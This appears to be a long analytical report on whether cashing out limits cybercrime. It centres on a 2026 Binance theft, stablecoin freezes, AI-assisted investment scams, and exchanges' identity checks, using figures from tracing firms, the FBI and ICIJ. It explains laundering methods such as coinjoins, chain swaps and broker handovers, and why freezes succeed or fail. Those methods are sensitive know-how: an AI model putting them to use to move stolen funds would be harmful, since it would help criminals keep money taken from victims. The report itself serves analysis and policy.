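Incident counts vary widely by source. According to Unchained, Blockaid found 3.4 times as many incidents in those six months as in all of 2025, which implies about 62 for that year. TRM found 83 in the first half of 2025 alone, so some of Blockaid's increase probably reflects better coverage. For the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives two counts, 268 and 107. The corresponding loss totals were much closer, at $1.28 billion and $1.18 billion,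 presumably because most of the incidents that only one count included were small.

TRM's conclusion in its half-year report, "More hacks did not mean more money," was correct for those six months, but the Binance theft soon pushed the year's losses far above those of 2025. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, gives losses of $8.74 billion for 2026 by early November, against $2.51 billion in 2025. Without the largest theft of each year, about $6.3 billion from Binance in 2026 and $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025, losses still more than doubled, from roughly $1.0 billion to roughly $2.4 billion. The April thefts account for a good part of that increase.

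Whether more attacks mean more money therefore depends on which attacks become more common. Many more small contract exploits would barely affect the total, but one more theft from a large exchange could double it. The supply of rich targets and the skill needed to break into them explain this pattern better than the difficulty of cashing out does. A limit on how much thieves can launder would not explain why most thefts are small, since small sums are usually easier to launder. The difficulty of laundering $6 billion also did not deter the Binance thieves from taking it. But North Korean hackers may be unusually patient, and other thieves might see little point in stealing so much.

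The role of AI in the largest thefts is disputed, and TRM's own statements differ. Bloomberg Government's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported in May that, according to TRM, the April attackers appeared to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. In August, TRM attributed both thefts to social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and wrote that no one had shown that AI generated the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts. It thought AI was probably making the deception cheaper and more successful.

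### Investment scams

According to TRM Labs, AI has spread further in scams than in any other type of crime, and scams are the only type it rates as "mature" in the use of AI. Chatbots that adapt to the victim's language have replaced people following scripts, and scammers increasingly use live deepfakes to show a false face on video calls instead of hiring a stand-in. The share of reported scams that involved AI has grown about thirteenfold since 2022.

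TRM cites FBI figures showing that losses to long-running investment scams, known as "pig butchering," also rose, from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI's category covers cryptocurrency investment scams in general, so it may include some quicker frauds. The $1.4 billion increase alone is larger than the total Chainalysis found ransomware gangs had received in 2025.

This growth is evidence against a tight ceiling on cashing out. If scammers had reached their cash-out limit in 2024, they would have had little use for another $1.4 billion a year later. They could have left the money in wallets, but a scam operation with a large workforce has bills to pay and cannot wait as long as a state's hackers can. There could still be a higher ceiling that scammers have yet to reach, or one that rises each year as launderers add capacity.

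It is harder to determine how much of the growth AI caused. Losses to these scams, the type of crime that uses AI most, rose by 24 percent, slightly less than the 26 percent rise in all losses reported to the FBI. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about 4 percent of reported losses in 2025, though many victims never learn that they were talking to a machine. TRM found that reported AI-scam losses rose 400-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but warns that the increase reflects a very small base and one exceptionally large report.

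Attacks may have grown faster than revenue here as well. The number of distinct pig-butchering scams that TRM tracks grew by 164 percent in a year, far more than the losses reported to the FBI. But TRM follows scams on the blockchain, while the FBI counts complaints, most of them from Americans. One gang can also run many scams under different names. Dividing the losses by the number of scams is therefore a poor way to estimate what a typical scam earns.

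Ransomware is a more useful comparison because both crimes collect cryptocurrency and eventually need an off-ramp, so a general shortage of off-ramps should hold back both. Yet scam losses grew by $1.4 billion in the year when ransom payments stalled at a much lower level. A more likely explanation is that ransomware victims know a criminal is asking for money and can refuse, while scam victims think they are making an investment. AI that makes the conversation more convincing therefore directly increases what the scammer takes.

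Ransomware could still have its own, much lower limit if ransoms are harder to launder than scam proceeds. Evidence that launderers charge more for ransoms, and that the difference has grown, would support this explanation.

### Telling the limits apart

The table compares how well each explanation fits the three crimes.

| Explanation | Ransomware | Cryptocurrency theft | Investment scams |
|---|---|---|---|
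| Cash-out | Weak, since gangs could still collect coins and claimed attacks have risen | Weak, since most thefts are small and the largest was enormous | Poor, since losses keep growing |
| Victim refusal | Strong | Does not apply, since thieves need no consent | Weak until victims recognize the scam |
| Better defense | Good, since backups reduce the need to pay | Possible, if large targets are better protected | Weak, since warnings have prevented only a small share of losses |
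| Few rich targets | Plausible, since gangs are seeking larger victims | Strong | Poor, since scammers can approach almost anyone |
| Under-reporting | Raises early totals by about a tenth | Changes incident counts more than losses | Large, and could hide or exaggerate growth |

For scams, the entry on defense is based on the FBI's Operation Level Up, which warns people that a scammer is targeting them. TRM Labs cites an estimate that the operation has prevented $225.8 million in further losses, about 3 percent of what victims reported losing to these scams in 2025.

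*Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) explains that blockchain-analysis firms report only what they can establish with more than 99 percent accuracy, so their totals probably miss a great deal of crime. The growth rates would still be right if the firms missed the same share every year. But that share can change, because firms keep identifying more addresses and victims may become more or less willing to report crimes.

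The most direct test of whether the difficulty of cashing out limits cybercrime would be to measure how long criminals' coins sit unspent. Chainalysis has already mapped the main laundering routes of the ten largest kinds of ransomware in 2025, so it could probably measure the gangs' unspent balances too. If those balances grew while launderers' fees rose, that would be evidence of a limit, especially if gangs then cut back their attacks. If balances stayed level and victims kept refusing to pay, the difficulty of cashing out would have little to do with flat revenue.

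To measure properly how often victims refuse to pay, researchers would need attack records from sources other than the gangs. Insurers and incident response firms know what attackers demanded, whether the victim could restore its files, and what it paid. If they pooled this information for similar companies from year to year, researchers could tell a fall in willingness to pay from a change in which companies hire help.

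The argument for a ceiling began with bank fraud, where it would be useful to know how many stolen accounts thieves leave untouched because they have no money mule ready. Banks could estimate this by comparing the number of accounts they know criminals have entered with the number from which someone tried to move money. If AI greatly increased break-ins while attempted transfers stayed level, a shortage of mules would be a likely explanation.

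## Whether tracing and freezing keep stolen cryptocurrency from being spent

The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 left coins worth billions of dollars in publicly visible wallets for weeks. A growing stock of unspent coins would be the most direct sign of a limit on cashing out, but coins also sit unspent when someone has frozen them or when the holder prefers to wait.

### How investigators follow coins

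Blockchain transfers don't record names, so tracing firms have to work out which addresses have the same owner, where coins went when they moved to another blockchain, and who controls an address.

A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once, and the payer needs the secret key to each, so investigators usually assume that addresses that pay together have the same owner. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and a later one on B and C, they group all three. An ordinary ether payment comes from a single address, so investigators look for shared habits instead. White writes that North Korean hackers fund their wallets and make test transfers in recognizable ways. The hackers also reuse wallets, and Elliptic linked one that received Binance's coins to an earlier theft from the exchange Bitget.

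Investigators follow coins from one blockchain to another largely by matching deposits to payouts. When a bridge or swapping service takes in ether on one blockchain and pays out bitcoin on another, they look for a payout of the right size at the right time. This works well for a large, unusual sum but badly for one of many similar transfers.

A group of addresses becomes useful once it has a label, such as the name of an exchange. Investigators can learn a service's addresses from court records, from the service itself, or by depositing a small sum with it. The FBI published a list of addresses that held Binance's coins, but Elliptic warned that fixed lists would miss much of the money. According to Greig, the launderers moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, so a wallet that passed a check could receive stolen coins a few hours later.

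Tracing firms also need a rule for mixed money. Suppose a wallet holds 30 stolen coins and 70 clean ones, and its owner sends out 50. One rule counts 15 of those as stolen, because 30% of the wallet's coins were stolen. Another counts 30, as if the stolen coins left first. The strictest treats all 50 as tainted. Firms that use different rules can therefore publish different totals even when they agree on every transfer.

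The assumption about shared ownership fails when strangers pay together. In a coinjoin, a form of mixing, many users combine their coins in one payment and each gets the same amount back at a new address. If ten people put in one bitcoin each and one of the coins was stolen, an observer has a one-in-ten chance of picking it out afterwards. The protection weakens as the thief's share of the coins grows, and if nine of the ten were stolen, an observer who picks one at random has a nine-in-ten chance of choosing a stolen coin.

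A trail on the ledger usually stops at an exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' deposits. Only the exchange's records show which customer later withdrew the money. Investigators also cannot see sales that happen off the ledger, so they can tell that coins moved to a new address but not whether the thief still owns them.

### Who can stop a payment

A stablecoin's issuer can block an address because it controls the program that records who holds the tokens. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer. People all over the world run the computers that maintain each ledger, and those computers accept a payment if it is validly signed with the address's key, which the thief has. Some operators could refuse to process the thief's payments, but others would soon process them.

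After the Binance theft, the FBI asked exchanges, decentralized finance companies and others to block transactions linked to the thieves. Several platforms replied that they were decentralized and could not stop anyone from making a transaction. But on some networks, people with emergency powers can intervene. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, moved about $32 million in coins from an address linked to the attack into a protected wallet, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

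A court can act against people and companies but cannot itself move coins on a ledger. On November 18, Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. The order covers a list of about 26,000 addresses, which Binance can update, and lets the company notify the addresses' owners through the blockchain. The $6.5 billion is the order's financial scope, not a sum anyone has found.

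| Who acts | What they can stop | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Its own tokens, at any address | Tokens that the thief has already swapped for something else |
| Exchange | Coins that reach its customers' accounts | Coins that go elsewhere |
| Network or protocol operators | Depends on the powers written into the software | Everything, if the software gives them no such powers |
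| Court | Payments by people and companies that obey it | Coins that only the thief's key can move |

Freezes can also affect people who had no part in the theft. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) notes that hackers did not own all the wallets that the issuers targeted. Someone who receives stolen stablecoins may not know where they came from.

### What the Binance freezes caught

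The thieves began emptying Binance's wallets on ten blockchains at about 20:05 UTC on October 29 and took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its USDT tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million of its USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relays TRM Labs' tracing.

Published totals for the frozen money range from $1.8 billion to about $3 billion, mainly because they cover different dates and include different things.

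| Date | Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, within 40 minutes | $1.8 billion | The first freezes by Tether and Circle | Novaknown |
| October 29, within about an hour | $2.3 to $2.4 billion | All early freezes by the two issuers | Chowdhary; EconoTimes |
| October 30 | About $3 billion | Assets that Binance said it had located with partners | The Korea Times |
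| November 12 | Over $2.7 billion | Assets frozen with US authorities' involvement | Sinkewicz |
| November 20 | $2.85 billion | Elliptic's count of frozen or seized assets | Radar Digital |
| November 23 | Over $2.9 billion | Assets that US authorities helped to freeze, seize or return | Justice Department |

The one-hour figures come from *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) and *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the increase over the first 40 minutes came from Tether, whose total reached nearly $1.57 billion, according to *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (The Korea Times, 2026). The November 12 figure comes from *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Binance's early $3 billion may have included coins that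 it had found but that nobody had yet frozen.

Estimates of the amount stolen differ less. Binance puts it at $6.34 billion, TRM Labs at $6.36 billion and Elliptic at $6.43 billion, and the gaps come from how each firm values the assets. Based on Elliptic's figures, 44 percent of the stolen money had been frozen or seized by November 20.

Another $2.35 billion was still at addresses that Elliptic tied to the theft. Investigators had traced that money, but the holder could still move it. The remaining $1.2 billion or so was in neither category. Some of it had gone through laundering services, but falling prices probably explain part of the gap. If Elliptic valued the holdings at November prices, and everything except 18,270 bitcoin was ether, the same coins would have been worth about $2.8 billion on October 30. Roughly $500 million of the missing $1.2 billion would then be due to falling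 prices rather than laundering.

Binance had not disclosed by then how much it had recovered. The independent investigator SomaXBT counted $32 million as recovered, but this was the money that Arbitrum's council had moved, which stays locked until the network's governing body votes to release it. White expects Binance to get back nearly all of the frozen USDT and USDC, because the issuers can replace the tokens. Most victims recover a smaller share of their money. Global Ledger, which sells blockchain tracing, covers 255 thefts in its *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) and estimates that about 7 percent of the money was returned.

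### The contrast with Bybit

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Companies and investigators froze only about 3 percent of it. Blockworks describes a 2022 theft from the collapsing exchange FTX that helps explain why.

| Theft | Amount | Form of the assets | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX, November 2022 | $477 million | Stablecoins and other coins, many of which the thief swapped for ether | About 6%, by Tether early on |
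| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Ether | About 3% |
| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.4 billion | At least 37% in USDT and USDC, with much of the rest in ether and bitcoin | 44% by November 20 |

The type of asset explains most of the difference between the Bybit and Binance cases. *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time* (Morris, 2025) reports that the Bybit thieves took ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. Tether and Circle alone froze about $2.4 billion in the Binance case, or 37 percent of the total. All other freezes added about 7 percentage points. These included about $200 million frozen by Ripple and $27 million in stablecoins frozen by partners of World Liberty Financial. If Ripple's freeze also involved tokens that it issues, only about 6 percent of the assets without an issuer had been frozen, which is not far from the Bybit figure.

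The issuers had to freeze stolen tokens before the thieves could swap them for other assets. Circle blocked its tokens before the thieves had converted any. Tether froze $31 million held by the FTX thief, who swapped other stablecoins for ether at poor prices before they could be frozen. Such quick freezes are rare, because victims often discover a theft late or are slow to disclose it. Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) found that thieves had moved the money before disclosure in about 195 of the 255 cases. The average delay before disclosure fell from about 23 hours to 11, which is still many times longer than Tether and Circle took.

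Better tracing probably contributed little to the early freezes. In the first hour, most of the stolen stablecoins were only about one transfer away from Binance's wallets, and Binance knew which payments it had not authorized. Tracing matters more later, when exchanges have to recognize coins that have passed through thousands of addresses.

In the model, freezing raises the share lost (k) but does not cap the total. Thieves can also learn from the loss by targeting ether and bitcoin or by swapping stablecoins sooner, so 44 percent may prove unusually high.

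### Why billions sat still

Soon after the theft, the attackers held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) and Novaknown's account of it. A week after the theft, Elliptic counted $3.1 billion that the thieves had not yet laundered. Both figures could be right, because the thieves were still converting other coins into ether.

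On November 17 the holders began emptying the large ether wallets, and over the next three days they moved about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, out of five of the nine largest. They sent most of it to new addresses in batches of 12,000 and converted only about 39,000 ether, or 8 percent, into bitcoin. By November 20 at least $149 million in bitcoin had gone through coinjoins, about 90 percent of it since November 17. The 18,270 bitcoin had still not moved by that date. iFynx's *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026) puts the coinjoin total at $342 million by November 28, and reports that more than $600 million had passed through a decentralized service that swaps coins between blockchains.

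The size of the haul suggests that laundering capacity was short. The same hackers had moved faster with smaller sums. The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus hackers behind $1.4 billion crypto theft from Bybit* describes laundering under way within days. In April 2026 the thieves who robbed KelpDAO of about $300 million, whom the FBI also identifies as TraderTraitor, quickly began routing some $175 million through services that obscure its origin, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). People familiar with the FTX theft told Blockworks that the amount stolen might be too large for that thief to mix successfully.

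Large swaps are also expensive. Many decentralized exchanges set prices by a formula that keeps the product of the two coins in a pool constant. If a pool holds x ether and y bitcoin, someone who puts in d ether receives

y × d / (x + d)

bitcoin. In a pool with 10,000 ether, a sale of 100 ether brings about 1 percent less than the quoted price, while a sale of 1,000 brings about 9 percent less. Other traders then restore the balance, so a seller who waits between sales loses less. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis told Greig that the thieves' programs start the next stage of laundering when a wallet receives funds or "liquidity is available," meaning that there are enough coins to trade against. That sounds like a queue for limited capacity.

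A shortage of laundering capacity explains the long pause less well. Between November 20 and 28, coinjoins took in about $24 million a day, if Elliptic's count and iFynx's are comparable. At that pace, the holders could have mixed more than $400 million between October 30 and November 16, but they had mixed only about $15 million by then. People who urgently need scarce laundering capacity don't usually leave it unused for more than two weeks. The holders may have been waiting for attention to fade, negotiating with buyers or preparing the next stage.

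The holders therefore seem to have chosen to wait at first, and limited capacity may have set the pace once they started. At $24 million a day, mixing the $2.35 billion that remained on November 20 would take a little over three months. That is a long delay for a criminal who needs the money, but not a permanent barrier.

The thieves who robbed Bybit had turned all the stolen money into ordinary or hard currency by September 2025, according to a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team finding cited in *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute.

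If 3 percent of the Bybit money was frozen, the hackers or their partners can't have cashed out quite "all" of it, but they did cash out more than $1.4 billion in about seven months, or roughly $200 million a month. At that pace, the $3.6 billion from Binance that had escaped freezing would take about a year and a half to cash out. The network can handle at least this pace and may be able to handle more, because nobody has shown that it was working at its limit. If the Binance thieves finish much sooner, then either the network had more capacity than the Bybit case suggested or its capacity has grown.

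### What waiting cost

Anyone who holds stolen ether while its price falls loses money. Ether's price was $2,178 on October 30, according to the Korea Times. The 488,000 ether that moved between November 17 and 20 was worth $860 million, or about $1,760 each, 19 percent less than on October 30.

| | October 30 | November 17 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one ether | $2,178 | About $1,760 |
| Value of 488,000 ether | $1,063 million | $860 million |
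| Proceeds at a 15 percent discount | $903 million | $731 million |

The wait cost the thieves about $203 million on this ether alone, though they acquired some of it after October 30, so the exact loss may differ. The 18,270 bitcoin lost about $217 million more in value as the price fell from $76,368 to about $64,500.

Waiting three weeks cost about as much as accepting the 10 to 20 percent discount that Chainalysis saw on openly tainted coins. Selling the ether immediately at 15 percent below its market value would have brought in $903 million. In mid-November, the same ether would have sold for less than that even at the full market price.

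This does not prove that the holders were unable to sell. They could not have known that prices would fall, and if ether had risen by 19 percent, waiting would have looked like a good decision. Valuing the ether at the October 30 price also assumes that someone would have bought more than $1 billion of stolen ether at that price, when a sale of that size would itself have pushed the price down. But waiting exposes criminals to price swings that they could avoid by cashing out quickly, and that risk is a burden even if prices end up rising.

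### Who was holding the coins

These losses may not have fallen on North Korea. Michael Barnhart of DTEX says that TraderTraitor sells its stolen coins to Chinese launderers almost at once, and he told Greig that it does so faster than other North Korean groups. He thinks observers who believe they are watching North Korea move the coins are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work."

The terms of the sale determine who bears the risk. If a launderer had paid a lump sum of $903 million for the ether on October 30, North Korea would have kept that money, while the launderer would have been down $43 million by mid-November, before any freezes. If the launderer had promised a percentage of the eventual proceeds, North Korea would have shared the loss. Launderers do have funds frozen. Owen and També report that in July 2024 Tether froze tokens in a wallet belonging to Huione Pay, a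 Cambodian payments business, after it received about $35 million connected to a hack of the exchange DMM.

There is good evidence that outsiders take over the stolen coins at some stage. Owen and També write that third parties may buy them from North Korea at a discount. They cite the investigation company ZeroShadow, which found that launderers and traders, many of them Chinese nationals, worked around the clock to move the Bybit money. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* describes laundering outsourced to brokers and underground banks. DL News reports that one partner in Hong Kong helped convert more than $100 million linked to Bybit. That is about 7 percent of the theft, so cashing out the rest must have taken other brokers, larger deals or both.

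The timing of the handover is less certain. Investigators infer it from changes in behavior, such as stolen coins mixing with the proceeds of investment scams. Elliptic told Owen and També that the handover can happen at any point but is believed to often happen on the Bitcoin blockchain. If the Binance thieves followed that pattern, they probably still owned the ether that sat unmoved until November 17. They probably still owned the untouched bitcoin too. A buyer would normally insist on moving the coins to a new address, because a seller who kept a copy of the old key could take them back. Barnhart's account therefore fits the money that moved in the first days better than the billions that did not.

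The handover of stolen coins to launderers could also explain why two accounts of the 2025 thefts seem to disagree. Global Ledger found that $1.97 billion of the $4.04 billion stolen that year remained unspent. If the Bybit thieves had cashed out nearly everything, more than three-quarters of what other thieves took would have to be unspent, which is possible but seems high. A launderer may instead have paid North Korea in cash and kept some of the coins, which would still appear unspent on the blockchain even though North Korea had cashed out. Unspent coins are therefore a less direct measure of a backlog in cashing out than they appear to be.

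Thieves who sell stolen coins to launderers still face a limit on cashing out, but in a very large theft the launderers could run out of capital before they run out of accounts. A launderer needs about $2 billion on hand to buy $2.35 billion in coins at a 15 percent discount. One without that much has to buy in batches or work for a percentage, and either way the thief has to wait.

### How far ordinary criminals resemble North Korea

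North Korea is not an exception in cryptocurrency theft, since it accounts for most of the money lost to hacks. White cites TRM Labs' estimate that its share this year was 76 percent, and Chainalysis puts it at almost 90 percent. But most cybercrime is not theft from exchanges, and most criminals have no government protecting them.

The security company Recorded Future (2023) found that North Korean hackers laundered money much as ordinary criminals do, but on a larger scale because they had state backing. These hackers can leave coins alone for months without fear of arrest by local police. A gang with wages to pay cannot wait as long, and its members may live where investigators can reach them. Blockchain records are also permanent, so a seemingly harmless mistake can help identify someone years later.

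Ordinary criminals steal smaller sums, which are easier to cash out. A thief with 500 ether, unlike one with 488,000, could sell them without moving the price much and would not need a launderer with billions in capital. Smaller cases also attract less attention, and few victims can get two stablecoin issuers, the FBI and a court in Abu Dhabi to act for them.

Freezing also works differently for other crimes. Ransomware gangs that demand bitcoin receive a coin that no issuer can freeze. Investment scammers who collect stablecoins are more exposed to freezing, but their victims may believe for months that they have made a good investment. By the time someone complains, the tokens may have changed hands many times or been exchanged for ordinary money. Binance had both freezable assets and an alarm within the hour, but most victims of cybercrime don't have both.

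Even in the Binance case, there were few signs by November 20 that the thieves had turned the coins into money they could use. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said further recovery depends on finding the funds at exchanges in time for authorities to secure them, according to EconoTimes.

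## Whether exchanges' identity checks close the exits

An exchange can hold stolen coins for the victim only if it notices them before its customer sells them and withdraws the money. Most countries with exchanges now require them by law to look for stolen coins. Criminals still send billions of dollars a year through exchanges, so the question is how much the checks reduce the amount they can cash out.

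### What the law requires

FATF's standard, which each country writes into its own law, requires exchanges, much like banks, to check customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the country's financial intelligence unit. Exchanges monitor deposits with software from tracing firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs.

Exchanges must also follow the "travel rule", which FATF extended from bank transfers to cryptocurrency. Suppose Ana asks her exchange to send bitcoin to Ben's account at another exchange. Ana's exchange must obtain details identifying both of them, keep a record, and send the details to Ben's exchange immediately and securely. Investigators who follow the coins to either exchange can then identify the other party. The rule does not cover transfers between two unhosted wallets.

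Anyone can send coins to an exchange's address, so an exchange can't block a deposit. But it decides whether to credit the coins to the customer's account, and can still stop the customer from selling or withdrawing them. The most important check therefore comes after the coins arrive.

### How many countries enforce the rules

FATF (2026) surveyed governments between February and June 2026 and also compiled the results of its formal country assessments.

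| Measure | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Have passed a travel rule law | 91 of 109 |
| Are in the process of passing one | 11 of 109 |
| Have the law and have taken supervisory or enforcement action on it | 36 of 91 |
| Require exchanges to hold a license or register | 95 of 130 |
| Have licensed or registered at least one | 76 of 130 |
| Met or mostly met the standard for exchanges' preventive duties, including the travel rule, when assessed | 43 of 149 |

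Among countries that answered the question, the share with a travel rule law rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 83 percent in 2026. The number with one rose only from 85 to 91, because fewer countries answered. Governments reported their own progress, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not reply. If those 58 have made no progress, as FATF assumes, about 18 percent of all jurisdictions have acted on a travel rule law. However, many of the laws are new, and some supervisors may still be helping firms comply before they penalize anyone.

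Counting countries also gives a small market the same weight as a large one. FATF lists 69 jurisdictions that make up about 97 percent of the cryptocurrency market. Only eight of them, including Cambodia, Vietnam and Russia, allow exchanges but have not yet passed the travel rule. On paper, the rule therefore covers most of the market.

The rule works only if both exchanges follow it. If each of two randomly picked exchanges had an 83 percent chance of being covered, both would be covered 69 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.83). Launderers don't pick at random, and they need only one route where the information goes missing. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes a large fraud case in which Nigerian investigators traced the money to several global exchanges but could not learn who had sent or received it. The transfers did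 not include those details, and the foreign exchanges and agencies the investigators asked did not reply.

### Where criminal money goes

BlockSec's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown of where criminal money goes. BlockSec, which sells blockchain tracing, followed money from known criminal addresses on the Ethereum and TRON blockchains until it reached a service the firm could identify. The table shows the results for three kinds of crime.

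| Crime and blockchain | Exchanges | Decentralized exchanges | Bridges | Mixers | Swap services without identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, TRON | 80% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Scams, Ethereum | 10% | 31% | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| Hacks, TRON | 7% | Not listed | 90% | Not listed | 2% |
| Hacks, Ethereum | 2% | 38% | 9% | 17% | Not listed |
| North Korean hackers, TRON | 65% | 7% | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
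| North Korean hackers, Ethereum | Not listed | 18% | 63% | Not listed | 1% |

BlockSec's low exchange figures for Ethereum leave out what happens after funds reach decentralized exchanges, bridges or mixers, because it stopped tracing them there. Those services pay out in cryptocurrency, so their users still need an off-ramp, which may be an exchange. The 80 percent for TRON is a better guide to where money leaves the system, because scammers there mostly hold the stablecoin USDT, which they can sell at an exchange without swapping it first.

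Half of the scam money on TRON went to two exchanges, HTX and Binance, in roughly equal shares. Kraken received 12 percent, and Huione, the Cambodian payments business, less than 3 percent. BlockSec concludes that authorities could disrupt most illegal money-making by restricting a few large exchanges. But concentration alone doesn't make these exchanges a chokepoint. A scammer shut out of HTX could try any of the dozen other exchanges that BlockSec names, whereas the spam sellers' banks were hard to replace.

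Chainalysis's figures seem to show the opposite. According to Particle News' *Chainalysis maps 75 billion in illicit crypto on public blockchains*, the share of transfers from illicit wallets that went directly to exchanges fell from about 40 percent in July 2022 to about 15 percent in 2025. But this share excludes money that passes through a private wallet on its way to an exchange, which BlockSec counts. Criminals could have caused the whole decline by sending money through a private wallet first.

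The amounts exchanges receive suggest that identity checks have not kept criminals out. CryptoNewz's *Illicit Crypto Holdings Top $75B as Bitcoin Dominates* reports Chainalysis's finding that exchanges have received an average of over $14 billion a year in illicit money since 2020, and nearly $7 billion in the first half of 2025, which is close to the usual pace. Exchanges' share of all laundering has probably fallen, because Chainalysis thinks total laundering has grown eightfold since 2020, but they are taking in about as much criminal money as before.

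Brokers are harder to count. Chainalysis put the Chinese-language networks' share at about a fifth, but a broker who sells coins through an exchange account would appear in BlockSec's figures as an exchange. These breakdowns show which company received the coins, but not whether the account holder was the thief, a hired launderer or a trader who had bought them in good faith.

### The Coin Laundry investigation

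*The Coin Laundry*, a November 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and 37 media partners, examined how exchanges handle criminal money. Its main finding concerned Huione, which laundered money for scam gangs in Southeast Asia.

ICIJ traced USDT from three of the cryptocurrency addresses that Huione had published in a quarterly financial report. The money went to more than 35,000 deposit addresses, which Binance and another large exchange, OKX, use to collect money from customers. ICIJ confirmed who controlled these addresses by checking that the money had moved on to the large wallets where the exchanges pool deposits.

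Binance customers received at least $408 million from Huione between July 2024 and July 2025, or more than $1 million a day. Two court-appointed monitors supervised Binance throughout that period. Binance had accepted the monitors in November 2023, when it pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-laundering laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. OKX customers received at least $226 million in the five months after OKX pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money transmitter in February 2025. More than $161 million of that arrived after May 1, when the US Treasury called Huione a "primary money laundering concern."

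Both totals are minimums because ICIJ followed only three addresses. But Huione was also a payments business, and ICIJ did not establish how much of the money came from crime. The finding is strong evidence that a closely supervised exchange kept accepting money from a source it had good reason to suspect. It is weak evidence that Huione needed Binance, because the $408 million is only about half of 1 percent of the roughly $73 billion that TRM Labs attributes to Huione Pay in 2025.

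Binance told ICIJ that it cannot block deposits and that it investigates customers who deal with Huione. It did not say whether it had frozen any of the money. OKX said it had restricted some accounts before the Treasury's announcement. OKX paused all dealings with Huione in October 2025, after the Treasury had finalized its measures and ICIJ had sent OKX detailed questions.

Two customer files that Binance gave to police in Minnesota help explain how such money gets through. One account, in the name of a woman with an address in a rural Chinese village, moved more than $7 million within months. Another, in the name of a 24-year-old woman in a village in Myanmar where most people cook over firewood, moved $2 million in nine months. Neither file recorded where the money came from. Erin West, a former prosecutor who reviewed the files for ICIJ, thought that either criminals using other people's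 names or trafficked scam workers had opened the accounts. Binance had a name and address for each customer, but these were of little use unless someone also checked how the customer had obtained so much money.

Former compliance workers described why exchange staff might not ask questions. A former OKX analyst said staff had a few minutes for each alert. Alessio Della Santa, who worked at Binance until September 2024, said he spent time on cases worth $2 or $3 and could not always see customers' home addresses. OKX replied that it reviews every alert thoroughly, with the help of AI.

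Identity checks can also work as intended and still not stop thieves from selling stolen coins. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, the North Korean thieves used a swap service to turn stolen ether into bitcoin. Over the next ten days, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million in ether from the same service. ICIJ found no evidence that the thieves controlled those accounts, and the service said they appeared to belong to traders who could not have known where the ether came from. If so, the traders supplied the bitcoin and took the ether to Binance under their own names, and the thieves never had to identify themselves to an exchange. John Griffin, a finance researcher at the University of Texas, told ICIJ that most exchanges treat money as clean once it has been through a swap.

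### A tiny share and a large sum

On the day the investigation came out, Binance responded that 0.018 to 0.023 percent of trading volume at the seven largest exchanges, including Binance, was directly linked to illicit wallets, according to DL News' *Chainalysis hits back at Binance over illicit crypto analysis*. ICIJ later reported that Binance put its own share for June 2025 at 0.007 percent based on Chainalysis's data and 0.016 percent based on TRM's.

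Both tracing firms distanced themselves from Binance's analysis. Chainalysis said it had not carried out the analysis and that the data seemed to leave out some crimes, including hacks and ransomware. It also objected that Binance had counted only direct transfers, which would miss money that went through even one personal wallet first. TRM said its data covered one month and a limited set of crimes, and that it had not compared Binance with other exchanges. Binance stood by its figures, and said it had made clear that the analysis was its own and that it was open to adding more types of crime.

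Counting only direct transfers could miss a lot of criminal money. Chainalysis has identified nearly $15 billion in wallets that belong to criminals and about $60 billion in wallets further along that received money from them, according to Particle News. These are balances, not deposits at exchanges, so they can't be used to correct Binance's percentages. But they suggest that the indirect transfers Binance left out could be larger than the direct ones it counted.

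Even if Binance's percentages were exactly right, ICIJ's findings could also be right, because a small percentage of Binance's trading is still a large sum. Research cited by ICIJ puts trading at the largest exchanges at about $35.2 trillion in 2023, of which Binance handled $18.4 trillion.

| Amount | As a share of trading | As a share of criminal money |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion a year | 0.02% of trading at the largest exchanges | About 9% of the $82 billion that Chainalysis thinks criminals laundered in 2025 |
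| $408 million from Huione | 0.002% of trading at Binance | About 10% of the $4 billion that Huione laundered from 2021 to early 2025, by the US estimate that FATF cites |

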